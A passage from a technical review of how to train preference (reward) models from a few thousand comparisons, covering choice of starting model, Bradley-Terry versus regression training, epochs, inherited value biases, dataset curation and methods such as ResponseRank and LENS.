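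They also found that scores fell in the stages after supervised fine-tuning, from 84.2 to 81.6 with DPO and then to 80.2 with reinforcement learning. They tentatively suggest that these stages concentrate on human preferences and slightly damage other abilities. Reasoning did fall most, by 7.3 points over the two stages, and Hermes 3, which also had DPO, scored below the pretrained model on reasoning. But Meta's Instruct model also had preference training, and its reasoning score is within about a point of the best. Preference training therefore doesn't have to damage reasoning, and something particular to the Tulu and Hermes recipes may be responsible.

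The drop during reinforcement learning is odder, because that stage rewarded correct answers in mathematics. The authors point out that only 31% of the reasoning comparisons in RewardBench are about mathematics and the rest are about code, but they don't settle on an explanation. The drop from DPO to reinforcement learning is also small. With 2,985 comparisons, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points either way for a score near 82, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the score varies with the random seed. The full four-point drop from supervised fine-tuning to the final model is harder to attribute to chance.

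The chat-tuned scores in the table match the paper's regression results, so the table compares models trained on ratings. The paper has no Bradley-Terry result for the pretrained model. The chat-tuned models scored far lower with Bradley-Terry training: 68.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 62.1, 58.6 and 58.8 for the three stages of Tulu 3. Supervised fine-tuning again gave the best Tulu model, but Meta's Instruct model went from one point behind it with regression to 6.6 points ahead with Bradley-Terry.

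In these runs, accuracy on Chat rose from 65.4% to 78.5% from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, while accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 53.9% to 38.6%. The model therefore preferred the worse answer in most Chat Hard comparisons. The later stages may have made the starting model more sensitive to polish, which helps with easy comparisons but misleads the model when the polished answer is wrong.

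Regression beat Bradley-Terry for 37 of the 40 starting models. The authors report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, but some of those models look undertrained. Falcon3 10B scored 95.5% on Chat with regression and 53.1% with Bradley-Terry, and a model that has learned anything useful should do better on the easiest category. The Bradley-Terry runs lasted only 106 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 20. The regression runs made two passes through about 20,000 rated answers, or roughly 600 updates if each answer counts as one example, and had five numbers to learn from for each answer. The two methods therefore weren't tested on equal terms, and the low Bradley-Terry scores are a poor guide to what a model can learn from 7,000 comparisons.

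### The same question with 350,000 comparisons

Malik and colleagues fill part of the gap, because they used the Bradley-Terry loss throughout and included pretrained models. While building RewardBench 2, they trained 120 preference models on two public mixtures of comparisons. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture has 80,000 from existing datasets. Together they are about fifty times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. The table gives the best run for each starting model after training on both mixtures.

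| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Tulu 3 8B after SFT | Tulu 3 8B after DPO | Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 74.7 |
| Precise instructions | 36.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Maths | 61.2 | 57.9 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
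| Safety | 82.7 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 83.2 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Ties | 54.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Average | 64.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

The Instruct models beat their pretrained versions by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. Both studies therefore favor starting from a chat-tuned model, although they used different losses, different tests and very different amounts of data. Training on more comparisons evidently does not quickly erase the advantage of chat tuning.

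Much of the gain comes from Ties, a small category of 102 questions that each have several right answers. It tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without large gaps among the right ones. The Ties score rose by 22.3 points for Llama and 16.5 for Qwen. Without Ties, the average gain falls to 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better may therefore see a smaller gain than the average that includes Ties.

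The small categories also make the averages less certain. If we treat Ties as an ordinary accuracy, the average has a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way, because the 102 questions in Ties count for as much as the 495 in Focus. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with identical settings, and the runs in each pair differ by about one point. The Instruct models' lead is larger than this noise, but the 3.3-point gap between pretrained Llama and Tulu after supervised fine-tuning is less certain.

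The studies differ on the later stages. Ahrabian's team found a fall of 2.6 points after DPO, while the result here is a rise of half a point, which is effectively no change. When Malik and colleagues trained on one mixture at a time, supervised fine-tuning scored slightly higher than DPO, by 63.5 to 62.0 on the Tulu mixture and 66.7 to 66.0 on the Skywork mixture. The later stages might therefore do a small amount of harm that fades as the number of comparisons grows, but the differences are too small to establish that. The search also favoured supervised fine-tuning, because the team did most of its tuning on that version and then reported the run with the best benchmark score.

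Malik and colleagues argue that abilities from the starting model carry over to the preference model. Safety scores fall after DPO while Factuality scores rise, which they write matches the strengths of the Tulu models themselves. The pattern is clearer in mathematics, where the preference model from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, above the 69.9 of one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters. Even the preference model from pretrained Qwen scored higher in mathematics than any from the 8B Llama models. Its overall average was 68.2, the same as that of the one from Tulu after supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of family can matter as much as the choice between pretrained and chat-tuned.

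Safety is the exception mentioned earlier. Chat tuning raised the safety score by 6.9 points for Llama, but Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 3.3 points lower than its pretrained version. With 450 prompts, a drop that small could be chance, but a gain as large as Llama's would have shown up. Any safety knowledge Qwen gained from Alibaba's chat tuning did not carry over to the preference model.

### How many passes through the data

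Most developers have trained preference models for a single epoch (one pass through the data) for fear of overfitting. Malik and colleagues tried training for one, two and three epochs. The table gives the average score on RewardBench 2.

| Starting model and mixture | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT, Tulu mixture | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
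| Tulu 3 8B after SFT, Tulu mixture | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT, Tulu mixture | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT, Skywork mixture | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu mixture | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second epoch helped or made no difference, and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every extra epoch lowered the score. Among the best models for each of the 18 combinations of starting model and mixture, eight had trained for two epochs.

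It is unclear how this carries over to a small dataset. Repeating a few thousand comparisons makes them easier to memorise, but one epoch contains so few updates that the model may not learn much, as seems to have happened in some of the Bradley-Terry runs on HelpSteer2-Preference. It seems reasonable to plan for two or three epochs at a low learning rate and use performance on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop.

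### Can benchmark scores identify a good starting model?

Training every candidate is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues asked whether published benchmarks could help rule some out. They collected scores on 33 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, mathematics and common sense, and compared them with the RewardBench scores of their 40 preference models. Several benchmarks correlated with RewardBench at 0.8 or higher. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models.

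A high correlation across 40 models of very different sizes mostly means that a benchmark can tell weak models from strong ones. The developer wants to know which of the strong ones to take. The team therefore also measured coverage,

$$C(k) = \frac{|T_{\text{benchmark}}(k) \cap T_{\text{RewardBench}}(k)|}{k},$$

where $T(k)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring models. If a benchmark's top five include two of the five best starting models, $C(5)$ is 0.4. The authors kept only benchmarks that reached at least 0.4 for the top five and 0.7 for the top ten, and they describe the coverage near the top as low even for those.

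Combining benchmarks improved the overlap with the true ranking by 18% on average, compared with the best single benchmark. The authors fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, and it kept five predictors: two coding tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), a test about toxic language (ToxiGen), a test of following instructions (IFEval) and the number of parameters. The 18% figure is probably too favourable, because they used cross-validation to choose the regression's settings but then fitted it to all 40 models and seem to have measured the overlap on the same 40.

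The prediction was off by 3.2 points on average, and the six best starting models lie within 4.6 points of each other, so the method can rule out poor candidates but can't reliably rank the good ones. Adding estimates of what text each model had seen in pre-training cut the error to 1.7 points, but some of that improvement may be overfitting too, since it came from fitting several more predictors to 40 models.

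The ranking also depends on the training method. The five best starting models with regression were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon3 10B, Llama 3 8B and the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3. Only the first two were also in the top five with Bradley-Terry. The correlations appear to use the regression scores, since the study reports that all the models got 90 to 95% on Chat, which is true only of the regression scores. A developer with pairwise labels would do better to shortlist three or four models from different families and fine-tune each of them. A shortlist of four would take about 450 GPU-hours at the study's rate of about 110 per starting model, which covered both methods and all ten learning rates.

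### What the starting model leaves behind

Two preference models with the same accuracy can still favour different answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied such differences with a method called exhaustive token search. The preference model is given a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Sorting the scores ranks all one-token answers, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher chose to test.

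In earlier work, some of the same researchers applied this to two preference models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

To see whether this was a general pattern, the team used dictionaries in which psychologists have sorted words by theme. The themes include agency, which covers the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). The team tested ten public preference models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2, on 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

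The Llama-based models ranked words of agency (achievement) higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to the positive questions, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion (relationships) higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect approval and not just how familiar a word is. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five words of communion and none of agency, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

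The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went in the same direction whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. The scores on those themes may reflect a tendency to rank certain words highly in any context, which is hard to interpret as a value.

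#### Tracing the difference to pre-training

Public preference models vary in their data and training methods, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models before any training as preference models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 dictionary nouns as answers. The same difference appeared in both the pretrained and chat-tuned versions, so a developer can't avoid it by starting from the pretrained model.

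They also compared the probabilities of whole vocabularies. The idea comes from the mathematics of RLHF. If reinforcement learning with a reward $r$ turns a language model $\pi_1$ into $\pi_2$, with a penalty for straying from $\pi_1$, the ideal result is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

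$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

This can be calculated for any two language models, even if neither came from the other. For Gemma and Llama, the result is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

The raw ratio has a practical flaw. Suppose one model gives a meaningless token a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the other gives it $10^{-12}$. The logarithm of the ratio is −6.9, larger in size than the −2.5 for a word whose probability drops from 0.6 to 0.05, although neither model would ever write the token. The team therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

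$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p).$$

The common word now gets −0.81 and the meaningless token almost zero. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

With this measure, the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B was "Freedom". A formatting mark and "Love" were at the other end. The researchers compared every chat-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

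#### How many comparisons it takes to narrow the gap

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of preference models, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the other from the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair used the same data, and all runs used the Bradley-Terry loss, LoRA with rank 32, two epochs and batches of 16. They trained one pair on the 77,000 comparisons in a Skywork dataset and four more on samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

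During the Skywork runs, the team saved the models every 1,000 updates and repeated the token search. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the first check and narrowed over the first four. It stopped changing about a third of the way through training, without closing. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one for words such as "families", so the comparisons were moving both models towards the same scores, though neither reached them.

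Across the finished models, the gap between pretrained and chat-tuned starting points shrank as the number of training comparisons grew, and became small at roughly 100,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference. Larger samples also meant more updates, so the runs don't fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, but the Skywork runs suggest that training longer on the same data would not have closed the gap.

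A dataset of up to ten thousand comparisons is smaller than any of these samples. A preference model trained on one will probably keep most of the starting model's leanings on anything the comparisons don't address. The regularised training that Yang and colleagues recommend for small datasets might preserve even more of them, since public models trained that way still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

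In an additional test, a preference model built on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't shrink during training and was still there at 106,000 comparisons. The paper's main text also reports a remaining gap with Gemma, though the appendix describing the test mentions only Llama. The 100,000 figure therefore applies to one pair of models and is not a general threshold.

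The paper lists several other limits. The researchers trained only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and tracked only two of the many values that might differ. Using one-word answers restricted the questions they could ask, and model families are hard to compare because each splits text into tokens differently. Their earlier work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but these experiments didn't measure how often the leaning changes the choice between two full-length answers. The leaning may hardly matter for a model that checks citations in legal memos, but it could decide close cases for one that judges advice about leaving a job or a marriage.

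#### A lean towards the starting model's own answers

Malik and colleagues found another inherited preference, a slight bias toward answers from a preference model's own family. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then had preference models with different origins rank the answers. Because the eight models differed in quality, the team checked whether preference models from one family ranked that family's answers higher than other preference models did. Those from the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the preference models by training data.

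*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that five strong preference models were biased towards the styles of particular language models, and that they also had older problems such as favouring long or overconfident answers. The paper doesn't attribute this to the starting models.

Such a bias matters when a developer uses a preference model to choose between language models or to filter answers from several of them. If some of the answers came from the starting model's family, the preference model scores them slightly too high. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one model, so the bias has much less effect.

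### Newer starting models

All of these comparisons between pretrained and chat-tuned models use releases from 2024, and apparently nobody has published one for anything newer than Qwen2.5. *Skywork-Reward-V2* does have results for newer chat-tuned models. It trained preference models from Llama 3 and Alibaba's later Qwen3 family on the same 26 million preference comparisons. On RewardBench 2, the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to a clearly higher score than Qwen3 8B (84.1 against 78.2). The smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B led to almost the same score (74.7 and 75.5).

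That result is surprising because Qwen3 8B judges much better than Llama 3.1 8B before any preference training. When *Auto-Rubric* (2025) simply prompted the two models to judge the answers in RewardBench 2, Qwen3 scored 74.4 and Llama 3.1 scored 43.8. The two papers used different procedures, and training on 26 million comparisons could override much of what a starting model had learned. The reversal is therefore only suggestive, but it is a reason not to choose a starting model by how well it judges when prompted.

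Newer open models have usually had much more reinforcement learning than Tulu 3, and the two main studies disagree about the effect of that stage. Ahrabian's team saw a loss with a small dataset, while Malik and colleagues saw none with a large one. If the publisher has released a version from before reinforcement learning, a developer with a few thousand comparisons should include it in the shortlist.

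## How good a preference model do a few thousand comparisons give?

With a strong chat-tuned starting model, a few thousand careful comparisons are enough to train a preference model that ranks ordinary answers well. Nvidia's team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 comparisons, and it scored above 90% on RewardBench. But the best model from that project still scores a polished wrong answer higher than a plain right one about half the time. Both results make sense given how little information the labels contain.

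### What 7,000 labels can teach

A label showing which of two answers won carries at most one bit, so 7,000 comparisons carry at most 7,000 bits, or 875 bytes. That is about as much as a paragraph of plain text. Errors reduce it further. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, each one carries only

$$1 - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

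bits about the true preference. With 10% errors, 7,000 labels hold about 3,700 bits, and with 25% errors about 1,300. The prompts and answers contain far more text than that, but the Bradley-Terry loss never asks the model to predict it.

A standard result in learning theory gives a feel for what so few bits can do. Suppose someone fixes a list of scoring rules before seeing the data, each with a description of $b$ bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any rule on the list that fits all $n$ labels has an error rate on new comparisons of at most

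$$\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $n = 7{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error rate of 5%, $b$ is about 500 bits, or some sixty characters of text. That is too few to explain how to recognise a good answer from its raw words. But choosing 30 of the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's final hidden state and giving each an eight-bit weight takes only about 490 bits. These figures only indicate the scale, because the bound assumes error-free labels and fine-tuning isn't restricted to rules this simple.

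Fine-tuning on a small dataset can therefore select features that the starting model already computes and weight them, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the model doesn't represent the difference between mitochondria and ribosomes, one label on a pair of texts about them shows only which text was preferred, and thousands of labels on other subjects add nothing about cell biology.

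Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference, and their results fit this account. The table gives RewardBench scores before and after training.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Judge trained to name the winner | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Judge trained to explain, then name the winner | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
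| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry, then extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison, since both models read the two answers together and name a winner. Training added six points. The safety score rose by more than ten points and the reasoning score by about five, although the dataset contained no unsafe content and the team had removed prompts with code, which make up much of the reasoning category. The model can't have learned about dangerous requests or software bugs from these comparisons, so it must have learned to use what it already knew.

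Annotators had also explained why they preferred one answer. These explanations contain far more information than the labels, yet the judge trained to write them scored lower than the one trained only to pick the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns the reasons more effectively without them, but caution that more structured explanations might work better.

Weighting each comparison by the strength of its preference did help. The weighted loss is $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which amounts to including the clearest comparisons three times. An older alternative, $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, favors a wider score gap on those comparisons and did no better than the plain loss. The last step, extrapolation, moves the weights further along the line from the regression model to the Bradley-Terry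 model trained from it. This added 0.4 points, but the step size was chosen from nearly 30 candidates, so the gain could be luck. Each score in the table has a sampling error of about one point either way, so the order of the bottom four rows is uncertain.

### Quantity against quality

Training on a larger dataset can produce a much worse preference model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Llama 3 70B models trained on the much larger HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60% on Chat Hard. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

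*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly. The team gathered 378,000 public comparisons and cut them to about 80,000. Synthetic pairs from Magpie, each scored by an existing preference model, made up 93% of the pool. The team kept the top 30% of pairs about mathematics and code and the top 10% of the rest. For safety, it kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of its own model already ranked correctly, because training on all of them harmed general accuracy more than it improved safety. The test also included a separate public pool of 700,000 comparisons.

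| Training comparisons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, overall | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Chat Hard | Gemma 2 27B chat-tuned, overall | Gemma 2 27B chat-tuned, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000, selected | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |
| 378,000, unselected | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| 700,000, other sources | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |

Selection gained only 0.7 and 1.2 points overall, so the safest reading is that four fifths of the pool were redundant. The gap between the two pools is larger and lies almost entirely in Chat Hard. Part of that gap may arise because GPT-4 labelled some of the selected data and also parts of Chat Hard. Wang and colleagues found that their best model came within 2.2 points of the Gemma-based model on the subsets with human labels but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those with GPT-4 labels.

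About 5,000 of Liu and colleagues' prompts overlapped with RewardBench, but removing them raised the scores slightly. Further filtering raised the Gemma-based model's score to 96.8. The researchers did not release that version because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better model or overfitting to the benchmark.

Later tests justified the caution. *Skywork-Reward-V2* evaluated 31 leading open models on newer benchmarks and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks did not consistently rise. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had trained on very similar data.

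#### Why adding up public datasets fails

The same project pooled 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In an early version, training on an extra 12 million uncurated comparisons failed to beat the model trained on the small seed set. Most of the pool's labels came from language models and earlier preference models, and many were evidently wrong. The strongest evidence is that putting back some of the comparisons the team had discarded, with their labels reversed, raised the final 8B model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a set of labels makes it more accurate only if more than half of them are wrong. If 80% are wrong, for example, 80% are right after reversal.

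Curation began with eight rounds involving both people and language models. In each round, the team tested the current preference model on human-checked comparisons and searched the pool for similar ones. They retrieved eight for each comparison the model ranked wrongly and $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$ for each it ranked correctly, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the human label. A correct ranking with $p = 0.6$ therefore added four comparisons, while one with $p = 0.9$ added one. Language models labelled the new comparisons after being shown similar human-checked examples. The rounds produced about a million comparisons, and the resulting preference models then helped filter the rest of the pool down to 26 million.

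Human work made the most difference. In a test on one round, human curation improved the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone improved it by 0.1. How the annotators worked also mattered. A model that scored 71.0 rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had notes on what a good answer to each prompt needs, and to 74.2 when they had search engines, code execution and other tools. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from better-equipped annotators than from more quick judgements.

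More data did help when it was curated. An 8B model passed the previous best open model, which has 70 billion parameters, after about 290,000 comparisons, and it kept improving with more. But 290,000 is about thirty times the upper end of a small dataset. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reports that when the finished 8B model's scores were used to label training data, the language models fine-tuned on that data were significantly worse.

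Correct comparisons can also teach a model the wrong thing. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four linear scoring layers on frozen features from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons. Accuracy depended on the size of the score gaps the training data produced and on how well its comparisons connected to the kind of answers in the test. UltraFeedback's own training data gave the best accuracy. A dataset of Reddit votes connected better to the test but produced much smaller gaps.

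### Where the learning curves flatten

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest learning curve for small datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on increasing shares of MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. To imitate ordinary data collection, they trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tested against the majority judgement. Dropping ties left about 5,800 training comparisons. Each figure in the table is averaged over 30 runs with different splits of the data.

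| Comparisons, approximate | MultiPref, two epochs | MultiPref, three epochs | RewardBench, three epochs | RewardBench 2, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 33.2 |
| 1,160 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 37.7 |
| 2,900 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 46.2 |
| 4,600 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
| 5,800 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 52.6 |

On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, accuracy barely improves after about 1,200 comparisons, probably in large part because annotators disagree with each other. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rises another 14 points before levelling off near 4,600 comparisons. A developer who tests only on held-out data from the training set could conclude that more labels are useless while the model is still improving on unfamiliar prompts.

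Some of that climb comes from longer training. Three epochs over 580 comparisons in batches of 64 take 27 updates, against about 270 for the full set, and a score of 33.2 isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. The third epoch lowered accuracy on MultiPref and raised it on RewardBench 2, mostly in the category that tests whether an answer stays on the question. Results also vary more between runs when the sample is small. The standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 4.8 points with 580 comparisons and 2.7 points with the full set.

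More data or a larger starting model raises the score well above 52.6. Malik and colleagues got 72.8 from the same starting model with 350,000 comparisons, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* got 84.1 with 26 million. Nvidia's 70B model, trained on HelpSteer2's 6,766 comparisons and its ratings, scored 76.7. These scores are only roughly comparable, because the settings differ and Kaufmann and colleagues left out long answers. Still, Nvidia's starting model had nine times the parameters of the one Malik and colleagues used, which seems to have made up for having about a fiftieth of the comparisons.

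*WorldPM* (2025) found a similar split at much larger scale. Extra data improved results on tests with definite answers or planted errors, but there was no clear trend on open-ended questions of taste.

Generative judges can level off early too. *CDRRM* (2026) has one model write a rubric, a list of criteria for the given prompt, and trains a judge to apply it. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The paper attributes this to the rubric, which simplifies the judge's task. If so, a judge that has to find the criteria itself may not level off as early.

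The number of different prompts matters when reading such curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains newer Qwen3 models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so its smallest set covers only two prompts and 6,000 comparisons would cover 20. HelpSteer2-Preference has a different prompt for nearly every comparison, so the two datasets can't be compared by size alone.

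### Getting more from each comparison: preference strength

A binary label treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues designed, adds information about which preferences are stronger. It works as follows:

1. Collect a rough signal of strength for each comparison, such as how far annotators agreed or how quickly they decided.
2. Group comparisons for which the signal means the same thing. Response times, for example, are compared only within one annotator's work, since some people are simply slower.
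3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, and put an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the model so that its score gaps reproduce the ranking.

The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. For $k$ comparisons with score gaps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, strongest first, it is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{e^{\Delta_j} + \dots + e^{\Delta_k} + 1}.$$

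The 1 is $e^0$, from the imaginary comparison. Because of it, the model still has to score the preferred answer higher in every comparison. With a single real comparison, the formula becomes $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose four annotators agree on one comparison and barely favour the winner of another. If the model's score gaps are 1.7 for the clear comparison and 0.5 for the close one, the loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.76. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.64 either way, so it does not penalise the swap.

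With agreement as the signal, the method raised the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 55.6 and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Below about 1,200 comparisons, it had no advantage on that test. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" instead added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response times gave a worse model than ordinary training. MultiPref's annotators also had to write justifications, so the time they took is a poor measure of how hard the choice was.

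Measuring agreement took four judgements per comparison, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. The method suits a project that already pays several people to judge each pair. It also depends on using the agreement as a ranking. When the researchers instead put the same information into the Bradley-Terry loss as probabilities, accuracy barely changed. The strengths of the comparisons must also be fairly reliable, since the method did worse than ordinary training after the researchers shuffled half of them.

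### Making new comparisons from old ones

Another approach creates training examples without writing any text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start with 1,000 comparisons and keep Llama 3.1 8B Instruct frozen. Their method, LENS, works on the final hidden state of each answer.

1. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each hidden state into a cloud of points in a space of 16 dimensions and to rebuild the original from a point in the cloud. An extra term in its loss pushes the clouds of preferred and rejected answers apart.
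2. The program adds random noise to the compressed points, keeps the most plausible results, and expands them back into full-sized hidden states.
3. It pairs new and original states from preferred answers with those from rejected ones.
4. A small scoring network trains on the original and synthetic pairs together.

For this to work, a synthetic pair must keep the order of the pair it came from. Tao and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with high probability, the gap in true quality shrinks by no more than

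$$O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) + O(\epsilon),$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ the error in rebuilding a hidden state. Close comparisons are therefore the ones most at risk of ending up with a wrong label. In practice, a noise variance of 0.01 worked best. Less noise produced near-copies, and much more produced unrealistic states.

In the best-of-16 test, each preference model picked one of 16 answers, and a stronger preference model scored the pick. The table compares LENS with the usual alternative, in which a language model writes new answers, another preference model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes all the weights.

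| Training data | HH-RLHF, LENS | HH-RLHF, new text | Reddit summaries, LENS | Reddit summaries, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original comparisons | 1.43 | 1.49 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Expanded to twice the size | 1.86 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| Expanded to four times | 1.94 | 1.78 | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| Expanded to eight times | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.48 | 1.23 |

The top row is further evidence that the starting model already has most of what a preference model needs. With 1,000 comparisons, a small network trained on the starting model's frozen features did about as well as fine-tuning all eight billion weights. But Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better when they used 8,000 comparisons and a smaller starting model.

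LENS helped at every dataset size the team tried, from 100 original comparisons, where the result rose from 0.68 to 0.93, to 50,000. Expanding the data eightfold and training took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours when the data was expanded with new text. Among simpler versions of the method, adding noise directly to the hidden states made little difference, and drawing new hidden states from a single bell curve made the preference model worse.

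The synthetic pairs contain no new human judgements, so they can't add information about what people prefer. They add the assumption that answers with similar hidden states deserve similar scores, and so work much like the regularisation methods for small datasets. That assumption is likely to fail when two answers differ only by one wrong figure, because their hidden states are nearly the same. Tao and colleagues measured success only with another preference model's scores and GPT-4's judgements of output from models fine-tuned on the selected answers, so it is still unknown how much LENS improves agreement with people.

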